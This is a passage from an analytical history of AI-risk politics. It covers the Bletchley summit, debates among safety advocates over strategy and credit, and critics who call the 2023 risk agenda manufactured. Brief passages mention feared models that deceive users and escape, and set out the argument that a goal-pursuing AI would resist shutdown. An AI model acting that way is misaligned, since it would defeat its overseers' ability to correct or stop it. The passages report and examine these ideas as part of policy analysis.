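According to TIME, Sunak's officials at first asked the laboratories for their model weights, an AI company's most valuable property, and the laboratories refused. Officials then realized that they could run their tests through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. They concluded that it was better to keep the companies friendly than to antagonize them. This looks more like a government discovering how little leverage it had than one that companies had captured from the start.

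Clifford gave a tidier account to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, saying that the government had not asked for full model weights "at this stage" because the tests didn't require them. He may have meant only the agreements then being negotiated, or he may not have known about a request made before he arrived. Either way, testimony on the record can leave out awkward details that unnamed officials are willing to disclose.

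### A role for Britain after Brexit

When Sunak announced the summit, he said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The journalist Isabel Hardman wrote in *What has Sunak’s AI summit achieved?* that he also saw leading the conversation about AI as a matter of Britain's identity after Brexit.

Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how well government works, assessed Sunak's motives before and after the summit. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, suggested that a prime minister with perhaps less than a year left in office might see AI as his best chance of a legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. But Gill also thought people should believe Sunak when he said the subject mattered, because a summit on AI would hardly win votes. This is a good argument against an electoral motive,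 but it does little to rule out a wish for a legacy, since leaders often pursue one through causes that voters ignore.

Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, also raised Sunak's legacy as a motive and mentioned speculation that he might want a job in Silicon Valley. Gill added a diplomatic motive, which was that Britain would want to show after Brexit that it could offer a flexible alternative to the rule-bound European Union. He inferred these motives from Sunak's situation and cited no one who had discussed them with Sunak.

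In March, ministers used Brexit to justify light regulation of AI. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented leaving the EU in her foreword to the white paper as the freedom to make Britain an "AI superpower". Commentators then used Brexit to explain the safety summit in November. Because the motive was present throughout, it can explain why Sunak wanted Britain to do something distinctive, but not why he chose to focus on extreme risks.

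While others attribute the summit to ambition, Dunn thinks Sunak had no choice but to offer Britain as a place for discussion. The country had let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 and had no foundation models of its own. But Sunak did have a choice, because dozens of other countries without leading AI companies held no summit.

Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he points out that Britain did not compete to host the summit, as countries do for the Olympic Games. He thinks that without Bletchley there would have been no such meeting, rather than a better one. Clifford's testimony partly supports him. AI was already on the agendas of the G7, the United Nations and the OECD, but none of them had put safety at the center. Without Sunak, governments would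 probably still have met to discuss AI in 2023, but without making safety the focus.

### Why the agenda was frontier risk

The summit's scope is much better documented than its origin, because officials had to defend the scope at the time. Shortly before the summit, Clifford wrote in PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* that ChatGPT was one point on an exponential curve and that it was a mistake to think of it as a watershed. He told MPs that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected investment in the models of 2024 to be 10 to 100 times as large. Nobody, including the companies, could say in advance what those models would be able to do. This was an argument for acting before the next models arrived and for concentrating on the most capable ones.

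Clifford also said governments had to be involved because companies know too little about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them properly, and because competition would push companies to release models sooner. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but he doubted it could take that long again now that it had serious rivals.

Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who testified beside him, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that existing regulators could use their powers over data, medicines or competition to deal with many of the AI harms the government had left out, but that "the gap has been on the safety side". Frontier safety was also simpler for the government to handle, because it could pay for one expert team to test models before release, while other uses of AI were spread across the whole economy.

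Sunak, Clifford and Mian all said, within about two weeks, that companies should not mark their own homework. They were evidently repeating an agreed message, so their statements count as one official explanation, not three independent ones. But that explanation is consistent with what the government published before the summit and doesn't depend on anyone's memory years later.

Greg Clark, the committee's chair, doubted that regulators were adequately handling the other harms. In 2021 the government had proposed a standard for public bodies to disclose how they use algorithms. It was voluntary and had produced only six reports since 2022, and the white paper did not mention it. The Record reported a similar loss of interest in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Ministers had once talked of turning it into an independent body with legal powers to scrutinize the public sector's algorithms,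 but the idea had fallen out of favor by the time Downing Street launched the Frontier AI Taskforce. The division of labor that Mian described existed formally, but ministers put far more effort into their half of it.

The agenda was also a little broader than its critics feared. Clifford said the summit included discussions of bias, elections and misinformation. In one demonstration, researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. He acknowledged that these were safety questions too and that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk.

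In his essay, Martin divides the people at Bletchley into doomers (who fear extinction), optimists (who see few dangers) and "securo-pragmatists" like himself. Securo-pragmatists think AI creates many separate problems, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and lost jobs, and that people can manage each with its own remedy. They deny that there is any single thing called AI safety. Martin's main argument comes from his old field, cybersecurity. He says governments worried in good faith about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and paid too little attention to the flawed software that let criminals and spies steal data every day. He fears that talk of extinction could divert effort in the same way.

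The analogy has limits, because a disaster that hasn't happened may still be possible, and attention to hacking is not wasted if it makes a disaster less likely. But Martin's categories help to separate the two halves of the summit's agenda, misuse and loss of control. National security officials did not need effective altruists or laboratory heads to make them worry about terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon. Their usual concerns don't explain the attention to loss of control as easily. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls Bletchley unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, the possibility that the companies would succeed in building artificial general intelligence. The warnings that Phillips, de Zoete and the chief executives brought to Downing Street explain the focus on loss of control better than Brexit or a prime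 minister's legacy does.

Sunak has continued to defend the choice. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said the series had begun with safety to address emerging risks, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026). But he told Francis Elliott, in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that he wished he had done more to help voters prepare for the changes AI would bring. Elliott's article is partly about how exposed British workers may be, and mass automation was one of the subjects Sunak's government had left off the Bletchley agenda.

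## How AI safety advocates tell their own history

For more than a decade before the Bletchley summit, a small number of researchers and nonprofits had warned that people might lose control of advanced AI. Some of these advocates now say their years of preparation produced results in 2023. Others credit ChatGPT and a few famous scientists, and say the organized movement contributed little. Still others think advocates wasted their opportunity or made matters worse.

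Much of the argument has taken place on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about superintelligence. People there write candidly, often soon after the events, but mostly for readers who already share their fears.

### The case that preparation paid off

Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, has claimed some of the credit. Berger (2024), writing as its head in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, said that the organization's early commitment to AI safety had helped raise awareness of the risks and bring about the first steps to reduce them. He pointed to the Center for AI Safety, a grantee whose statement on extinction made headlines around the world in May 2023. He added that other grantees had contributed to the Bletchley summit and to President Biden's executive order.

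The statement is his best example, because the Center plainly organized it. Contributing to a summit could mean anything from choosing its subject to merely attending.

In 2023, a LessWrong user asked in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* why nobody had made plans years earlier for persuading the wider public. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) One person replied that they had given up much of their technical work for outreach during 2022. Judging by the projects listed in the reply, this was probably Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director. The writer had expected interest in AI to surge in 2023, partly because well-connected guests at a rich person's party were growing anxious about it before ChatGPT came out. The outreach included a writing competition, which didn't produce the arguments about AI risk that the writer had hoped for,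 and an overview of catastrophic risks begun that winter.

This account is believable because it includes a failure and describes work that started before the public took notice. But it shows only that one organization was preparing. The Center's most visible success, the statement, came out after Downing Street had started discussing existential threats.

Other groups prepared by training people. GovAI, a research organization, started about ten years ago on the premise that AI would probably transform the world within decades. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls that premise speculative for its time. GovAI says that by 2025 people were going from its programs to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

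The columnist Ezra Klein explained how such work could matter in *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023), an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization linked to effective altruism. He said that in a crisis, officials pick up whatever ideas are around, as long as the ideas come from people they know and trust. A think tank's report may have only seven readers, but five could be congressional staffers working on the issue. Klein doubted that a LessWrong post would produce regulation, though he had seen ideas from such posts in policy papers. Because he was an outsider with twenty years' experience of Washington, his account is better evidence that the movement's ideas spread than the movement's own claims are.

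### The case that ChatGPT did the work

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that the AI safety movement had been less important than its members thought. He wrote that the timing of the year's events, including the pause letter, the extinction statement, the Senate hearing, the summit and Biden's order, suggested that the main cause was impressive new language models rather than any special push by effective altruists. Governments were responding, he wrote, even though AI had done little harm and had barely affected the economy. He expected substantial regulation by default and urged advocates to concentrate on making it good.

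The timing fits, but safety nonprofits had organized both the pause letter and the extinction statement, so Barnett was counting some of the movement's work as evidence that the movement hadn't been needed. People could also have drawn different conclusions from ChatGPT. A politician could have tried a helpful chatbot and decided that AI was easy to control.

Famous scientists helped prevent that conclusion. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and he didn't need effective altruism's reputation to get into the newspapers. But he also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so it's hard to treat the scientists' authority and the nonprofits' work as rival explanations.

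A commenter on Barnett's post suggested a comparison with governments that the movement had hardly influenced. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, although fears of extinction were less prominent there. The European Union proposed its AI Act before such fears were widespread. The commenter concluded that governments would have regulated AI without the movement, but that Biden's order would then have looked more like the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. On this view, ChatGPT led governments to act and the advocates influenced some of what they did, which seems more plausible than crediting either alone.

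Many advocates had expected governments to do nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there would never be a "fire alarm" for AGI, an event after which people could call for action without looking foolish. Another commenter on Barnett's post blamed these low expectations partly on the San Francisco Bay Area's techno-optimistic libertarians, who believe on principle that government is ineffective.

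The LessWrong side of the movement expected governments to ignore it, so it had little reason to draft laws. This counts against the claim that it had long been preparing. Open Philanthropy evidently expected more of the federal government, since it had paid for fellows to work in Washington from the summer of 2022.

### Leicht's case that advocates moved too early

By the end of 2024, some people in AI policy doubted there was much to take credit for. Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, made the most careful case in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), which reviewed the results of two years' work. California's SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophe, had failed. Biden's order was in danger. The EU had passed its AI Act, but it was unpopular in the member states most important to AI. Britain looked like the only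 exception, because its new Labour government had mostly kept Sunak's commitments.

Leicht's argument starts with the release of ChatGPT, which opened a policy window, a short period in which change becomes possible. Advocates rushed to use it before the most dangerous capabilities existed. They wanted rules for models that could help with major cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that could deceive their users and escape. Leicht thought these risks were real but doubted that this was the time to legislate.

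Advocates had to describe vivid disasters to justify strict rules on future models. They usually hedged, but the caveats got lost in hurried meetings and press coverage. Some officials came to think that AI-designed pathogens were a much more urgent danger than they were. When later evidence suggested that existing models added little to the biological threat, advocates who had relied on that example lost credibility.

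It was also hard to win support for the rules because their burdens would come first. Companies would have to fill in forms right away, while nobody's life would get noticeably better because a disaster had become less likely.

Advocates then gained awkward allies. In Europe they mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but they ended up defending the whole bill alongside civil society groups whose other demands annoyed industry and the right. In California the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, which made it easier for critics to say that the bill's supporters just wanted less AI. When advocates agreed with the leading laboratories about testing, other critics called the agreement regulatory capture.

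They also gave their opponents a reason to organize. Academics who favored open-source AI and companies outside the leading group mostly kept opposing SB 1047 even after its supporters made substantial concessions. Leicht expected these opponents to do better next time because they now knew one another and which attacks worked.

He thought advocates should have put their effort into the AI safety institutes. Governments had set up the institutes with little resistance, and the institutes had built expertise that people on many sides respected. Their troubles came mostly from regulation that governments had attached to them. Advocates could have secured the institutes' funding and legal status, then waited until the risks were tangible to fight over binding rules.

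The weakest part of this argument is its claim about lost credibility. Leicht names no official who stopped listening, and he admits that he may have overstated the opposition. Governments also probably wouldn't have created the institutes without the alarm he regrets. Britain's institute grew out of the taskforce that ministers turned toward safety only after the public warnings of spring 2023.

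Later events support him in part. Both institutes survived, though their governments dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California passed a safety law, SB 53, in 2025, so the opposition wasn't as effective as he feared, but it is a much weaker law. The LessWrong post *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) complains that it only makes companies like Elon Musk's xAI follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves.

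### "A fleeting window of opportunity"

In October 2023, Miotti and Wasil (2023) urged governments in *Taking control* to do almost the opposite of what Leicht later recommended. Both worked for ControlAI, which campaigns against extinction risk from AI. They wrote that world leaders had "a fleeting window of opportunity" and gave several reasons to act at once: experts and the public were worried, the models were powerful enough to frighten people but could not yet kill everyone, only a few companies could build frontier models, and the chips they needed were expensive and concentrated in a few places.

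They proposed a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which they said was about the size of ChatGPT. Only a new international laboratory, called MAGIC, would be allowed to exceed this cap. Developers of the larger models below the cap would have to show that their work was safe before starting it. Biden's order, issued the same month, set its threshold a hundred times higher and only required companies above it to notify the government.

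Miotti and Wasil also set out before the Bletchley summit what would count as success. An "adequate" result required governments to acknowledge that continued frontier development posed an extinction risk and to agree in principle to limit the growth of models. The governments that attended recognized the possibility of catastrophic harm but agreed to no such limit. The summit fell short of this standard, but Open Philanthropy counted its grantees' part in it as an achievement.

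Leicht and the ControlAI writers agree that the most dangerous capabilities didn't exist in 2023, but they disagree about whether smaller disasters will come first. If AI improves fairly smoothly, some medium-sized harm will probably give governments another chance to act, with better evidence and more public support. If it improves in sudden jumps, they may not get one, and Leicht concedes that his argument is less persuasive in that case.

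Leicht and his opponents also differ over what voters would have supported. Miotti and Wasil cite polls in which 82 percent of respondents preferred to slow AI down and 78 percent wanted a "global watchdog". Advocacy groups, including their own, published the polls, and respondents can agree with a pollster without giving anything up. Leicht's doubts about the strategy weren't just hindsight, because Klein had already warned that a pause "because we think you're going to kill everybody" would not be a winning position. Klein preferred to make companies meet a standard before release, such as explaining how their models work, which would slow them down for a reason people could accept. He noticed that attention to AI was already fading in 2023 and expected Congress to legislate only after something went wrong.

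A later chance came in 2026, if Mallaby is right that Anthropic's Mythos made the Trump administration willing to discuss regulation. Mythos's skill at hacking is roughly the kind of tangible risk Leicht had recommended waiting for. But the next warning might not come in time, even if this one did.

### Too alarming or too quiet?

A later explanation for the missed opportunity comes from ControlAI's side of the movement. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the danger of extinction. He blames policy groups that cared too much about looking respectable and acted as if officials had heard and rejected the argument, when nobody had made it to them.

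Leicht thinks advocates frightened officials too soon, while Alfour thinks they hardly spoke to officials. Both could be partly right, since advocates may have alarmed a few dozen well-placed people and never met the rest. If so, the remedy depends on whether those few dozen were the people who mattered.

*The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that forty current members of Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. That is up from a handful in early 2023 but still only about one member in thirteen. The writer, who meets senior policymakers, says that in more than half of those meetings the policymaker starts out below the lowest stage of a scale of political will.

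The rise in Congress is hard to reconcile with the idea that advocates had exhausted everyone's patience by 2024. Advocacy may not have caused the rise, because AI also became far more capable over the same years. A member who mentions loss of control in a speech may also never vote for a law about it.

### The quarrel over the laboratories

Before the Bletchley summit began, advocates were already arguing about AI companies' responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and decide how to manage the risks. Miotti and Wasil objected that developers in other dangerous industries have to show that their work is safe, whereas under these policies an AI company could carry on until a test showed that its model was dangerous. They also objected that a company could break its promise if it decided that a competitor was being reckless.

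Their suspicion looks more justified now than it did then. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* reports that Anthropic backtracked in 2026 on its commitment not to release dangerous models.

In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Richard Ngo (2026), who joined OpenAI in 2021, says that alignment researchers in his own community meant to make safety advance faster than AI's abilities but instead helped to speed up those abilities. His main example is ChatGPT.

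Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Others worked on WebGPT, which could search the web, and one argument for it was that searching would make models more honest. A researcher from that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Paul Christiano, who helped lead the work on training models with human feedback, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Ngo responds by citing an earlier OpenAI experiment in which people preferred the answers of a model trained with feedback to those of one more than a hundred times larger that had learned only by imitating good examples. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback made models more pleasant to use, but weaker evidence that nobody else would have built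 a popular chatbot soon afterward.

If Ngo is even partly right, it makes little sense to credit ChatGPT instead of the movement for getting politicians' attention. People from the movement helped to build ChatGPT and to start the race that politicians were then asked to control.

Ngo blames a fear of criticizing powerful people. He says it led the AI safety community to give Sam Altman, and to a lesser extent Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for years. He admits that he once voted down a post criticizing the community's silence about AI companies, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. That admission makes him a good witness to the mood of the time. He is less sure of the consequences, and says he can't be confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

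He also considers two current policies mistakes: trusting Anthropic too much, and trying to make the US government take AGI much more seriously. The second conflicts with the view that government attention is the movement's great achievement. A contributor to *davekasten's Shortform* on LessWrong explains the worry that an official who becomes convinced AGI is possible might decide to build it first rather than slow it down.

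*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* takes the other side on government, arguing that Washington is one of the few powers able to restrain a company like xAI. It, too, finds no better plan than trusting Anthropic. Under Ngo's first post in the series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, one commenter argued that Anthropic had done more good alignment work than whichever company would have taken its place, and would probably support efforts to pause. Another suspected that drawing attention to AGI inevitably inspires some people to race toward it. If so, the movement could have avoided the harm only by keeping quiet, which would have left governments without its warnings.

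In *Akash's Shortform*, Akash urged people at AI laboratories to consider quitting for government and policy work. He thought competition left them little room to change their companies, while governments were still undecided.

### What donors hear and what critics hear

Government science agencies have shown little interest in paying for alignment research, so most safety nonprofits depend on donors who worry about advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Many of these donors have strong ties to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses.

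Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. An organization that wants some of this money has good reason to connect itself with a famous summit or law. Donors can't see what would have happened without their grants, so they look at visible results, such as who signed a statement or where a program's graduates found jobs. The resulting history can overstate the movement's role even if nobody lies.

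Advocates have the opposite incentive when they answer critics, which is to play down their influence. After Politico reported in 2023 that a billionaire's network had taken over Washington's AI policy, anyone in the network who boasted of influence would have confirmed the charge. That December, Sella Nevo of RAND denied influencing the security rules in Biden's executive order. Three months later, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's grantees had contributed to the order. Both statements can be true, because Open Philanthropy had many grantees and Nevo spoke only for himself. But someone who read only one of them would think either that the movement had been a bystander or that it had helped write the policy, depending on which they read.

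Self-criticism can exaggerate too. Ngo blames alignment researchers for speeding up the whole industry, which credits them with more influence over events than Berger claimed. People who say the movement failed in 2023 also usually propose an alternative strategy. Alfour's diagnosis leads to the campaign he designed for ControlAI, and Leicht's leads to more institutions for policy specialists.

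## Writers who call the 2023 risk agenda manufactured

Safety advocates disagree about how much they contributed to governments' alarm over AI in 2023. Some of their critics think they contributed a lot, and blame them for it. These critics argue that politicians came to fear catastrophic AI because people who stood to gain from that fear had spread it, not because the evidence had changed. The critics come from opposite ends of politics. Accelerationists and free-market writers want governments to leave AI mostly alone, while researchers and campaigners concerned with present harms want more regulation, aimed at discrimination, loss of privacy and other damage that AI already does.

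### Baptists and bootleggers

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) called the fear of AI a moral panic that various people were using to demand new laws. He published the essay on June 6, a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

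To explain who was using the panic, Andreessen borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. In the 1970s, Yandle was looking for ways to make proposed federal regulations less costly, and was surprised to find that some companies feared he would get rid of the rules. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such a law because they think Sunday drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because their legal competitors have to close. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and the bootleggers make the money. George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture had already explained why firms want rules that keep out rivals, and Yandle explained why they do better with sincere allies.

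In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who honestly believe AI might kill everyone. The bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government approved a few large companies and kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks are now much larger.

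Yandle's theory explains why a rule passes and survives, but not whether the rule is good, since Sunday drinking may do harm whoever profits from a ban. Andreessen accepts this and promises to consider the arguments on their merits. On extinction, he argues that AI is math and code that people own and control, that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, and that the people who fear it can't say what would prove them wrong. He then returns to their motives and compares them to an apocalyptic cult. The critic Alan Jacobs, who also finds extinction by AI implausible, complained in notes on Andreessen's essay that this is name-calling and doesn't answer the question.

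The usual argument about loss of control doesn't require AI to be alive, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to stop people from shutting it down, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The toaster comparison doesn't address this argument, though the argument may be wrong about real systems.

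Andreessen also defines "bootlegger" very broadly. He writes that anyone who takes a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably one, including people at universities and think tanks. By that standard he might be one too. According to TIME, his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. Those start-ups would gain if no license were required, much as OpenAI might have gained from holding one.

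Yandle has since applied the theory to AI himself, more cautiously. In the Reason article *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, he writes that Altman's call for regulation "may well be altruistic", but that OpenAI would also gain an advantage by helping to set the standards for everyone else. He adds that Microsoft and Google soon also asked for regulation, and that Microsoft's president compared an AI license to a driver's license.

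According to Yandle, regulation is especially durable when one group supports it for moral reasons and another for money. AI regulation had both kinds of supporters in 2023. Yet Congress never passed a licensing law, and the reporting requirement in President Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked the order. Perhaps the companies wanted regulation less than they claimed. Or perhaps investors like Andreessen who opposed it, whom Yandle's theory leaves out, were more powerful than its supporters.

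### A history of the panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, has spent years documenting what she sees as a panic over AI. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics are levelheaded. But they think frightening language crowds out careful debate and leads politicians to write rules that hold back useful inventions. They wrote the paper for the Abundance Institute, where Barkley directs public policy.

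Their story starts in June 2022, when a Google engineer announced that one of the company's language models was sentient. After ChatGPT came out, newspaper journalists worried at first about copyright and cheating students. The turning point came in February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had urged him to leave his wife. The pause letter and the extinction statement followed that spring. Journalists competed for the most alarming headline until Time promoted its June 12 issue with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY".

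Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that some campaigners treat panic as a business, and that AI companies use it as marketing, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. They also trace the funding of the groups behind the two statements. Elon Musk was the Future of Life Institute's main funder until 2021, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin donated memecoins worth $665.8 million to it. Open Philanthropy was the Center for AI Safety's main funder in 2022.

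The donors' money is real, but it plays a small part in these writers' own account of events. They call a columnist's strange conversation with a commercial product the turning point, and they don't claim that any donor arranged it. Several of their examples of extreme rhetoric also seem to come from people outside the donors' circle. Peggy Noonan, a Wall Street Journal columnist, wanted a pause of several years. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, wanted an indefinite ban, largely to protect people's economic security.

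The most extreme proposals in the paper also had little effect on policy. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an airstrike. Seven months later, Biden required companies to report their largest training runs.

### The same suspicion from the other side

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems, drew up its own taxonomy of "AI Panic Facilitators" in July 2023 and credited Weiss-Blatt with inspiring it. Its politics are very different from the Abundance Institute's. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, argues that fears about the distant future suit AI companies because they don't threaten current business. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it doesn't, nobody will care about profits. A company can also point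 to its safety research and avoid questions about the people its products harm today.

The claim that the 2023 risk agenda was manufactured fits proposals that cost companies little, such as a promise to study superintelligence, but not the six-month pause in training that the Future of Life Institute called for or a license that a regulator could revoke. The pause or the license could have cut into profits long before anyone learned whether people could control superintelligence.

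Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists weigh them against other risks. They argue that an expert's guess about human-level AI isn't like the known odds of a coin toss, yet multiplying that guess by an almost infinite number of future people makes the risk outweigh any present harm. They also describe a slower route to catastrophe that gets less attention, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against a danger that threatens everyone. Their point about multiplying guesses is a good objection to ranking risks by arithmetic alone, but not everyone who fears AI relies on that arithmetic.

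To show the movement's influence, these writers cite the fellow whom Open Philanthropy's program placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Chuck Schumer later chose Heinrich to help lead the Senate's work on AI. But Heinrich had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which is a simpler reason for Schumer's choice.

Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI researcher, was blunter at a human rights conference in June 2023. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she regards talk of an existential threat as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies, and she distrusts people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning about it. Her criticism describes some executives well but fits Geoffrey Hinton less well, because he left Google so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how that affected the company. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily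 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly treat the promise of all-powerful AI and the fear of it as two forms of the same hype.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that human-level AI is an illusion and that belief in it distorts how governments regulate digital technology. If he is right, governments have no reason to prepare for a superintelligence to escape. But many of the measures they took don't depend on a belief in human-level AI. Ben Buchanan said the chip controls don't, and a reporting rule based on computing power applies to a large model whether or not anyone calls it generally intelligent.

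### The argument in steps

Few of these writers set out the whole argument, but it seems to go like this:

1. In 2023 there was little evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. People who would gain from the fear of one, or whose donors shared it, spread that fear.
3. Governments took up catastrophic risk because of those people, not because of what AI could do.
4. As a result, governments neglected or damaged something more important.

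The conclusion is that interested parties manufactured the agenda of 2023 and that governments should have resisted it.

Few of these writers apply the claim about evidence to every kind of catastrophe. The main dispute is over whether people could lose control of AI. Andreessen, for example, agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. That danger doesn't require human-level AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

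The two camps disagree about what governments neglected. Andreessen thinks their earlier inaction was sensible, because hacking, theft and terrorism were already crimes and he knew of no proposed misuse of AI that was legal. In his view, the 2023 agenda endangered progress and America's lead over China. AlgorithmWatch thinks governments were neglecting people harmed by existing systems, so a summit on future models only prolonged the neglect. Andreessen would oppose AlgorithmWatch's remedies as strongly as he opposed licensing. In much of his essay, he attacks rules against hate speech and misinformation in AI, which he blames on the "thought police".

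They also disagree about who profits. Andreessen says the largest companies do, at the expense of start-ups and open-source developers. AlgorithmWatch's reasoning implies that the whole industry does, including the start-ups Andreessen funds, because governments aren't regulating the products it already sells. Someone who accepted Andreessen's account would expect strict rules that suit big companies, rather than the near absence of rules that AlgorithmWatch's implies. The United States had hardly any rules in the years after 2023, which fits AlgorithmWatch's account better, but Congress's inaction is a weak test here, as it was of Karen Hao's similar charge.

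### Sacks and the billion dollars

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, made this charge while in government. On October 14, 2025, he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

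Jack Clark, the Anthropic cofounder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark had opposed licensing in 2023, which would be surprising if he had been planning to capture regulators. A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), said in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI. He evidently felt he had to placate the White House, whatever influence Anthropic had in Washington.

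The next month Sacks claimed that a donor-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organizations and traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. That total includes money for AI risk research as well as campaigning, so an unknown share went to technical work that most Americans will never see.

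As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

Comparing China with the United States can't isolate the effect of the donors' money, because the two countries differ in so many other ways. Many Chinese people have watched their living standards rise along with new technology. Their government promotes AI, and their newspapers can't freely criticize its policies. To blame the donors, Sacks would have to show that American opinion of AI worsened as the donors' spending grew, or that Americans who saw more of the campaigns became more hostile to AI than similar Americans who saw less.

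The trend doesn't support his argument. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives the same two percentages and reports that the American figure had risen four points since 2022. The figure rose more in some other countries, including Canada, so the campaigns could have slowed the American increase. But Canadians were still about as skeptical as Americans.

Americans' reasons for disliking AI don't fit the theory well either. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not existential risk. If the donors' spending had created the public's dislike of AI, the public should share the donors' main fear. Adelstein also argued that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

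Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential but poses unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". It said it supports nonpartisan work to manage those risks so that people can enjoy the benefits. In its reply, it disputed Sacks's account of its motives but not his claim that its grants changed public opinion.

### Did extinction crowd out other harms?

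Both camps say that talk of extinction draws attention away from other risks. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, reconstruct this "distraction argument" from interviews and opinion articles. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer those debates toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. These effects, the argument goes, distract people from the harm AI does today.

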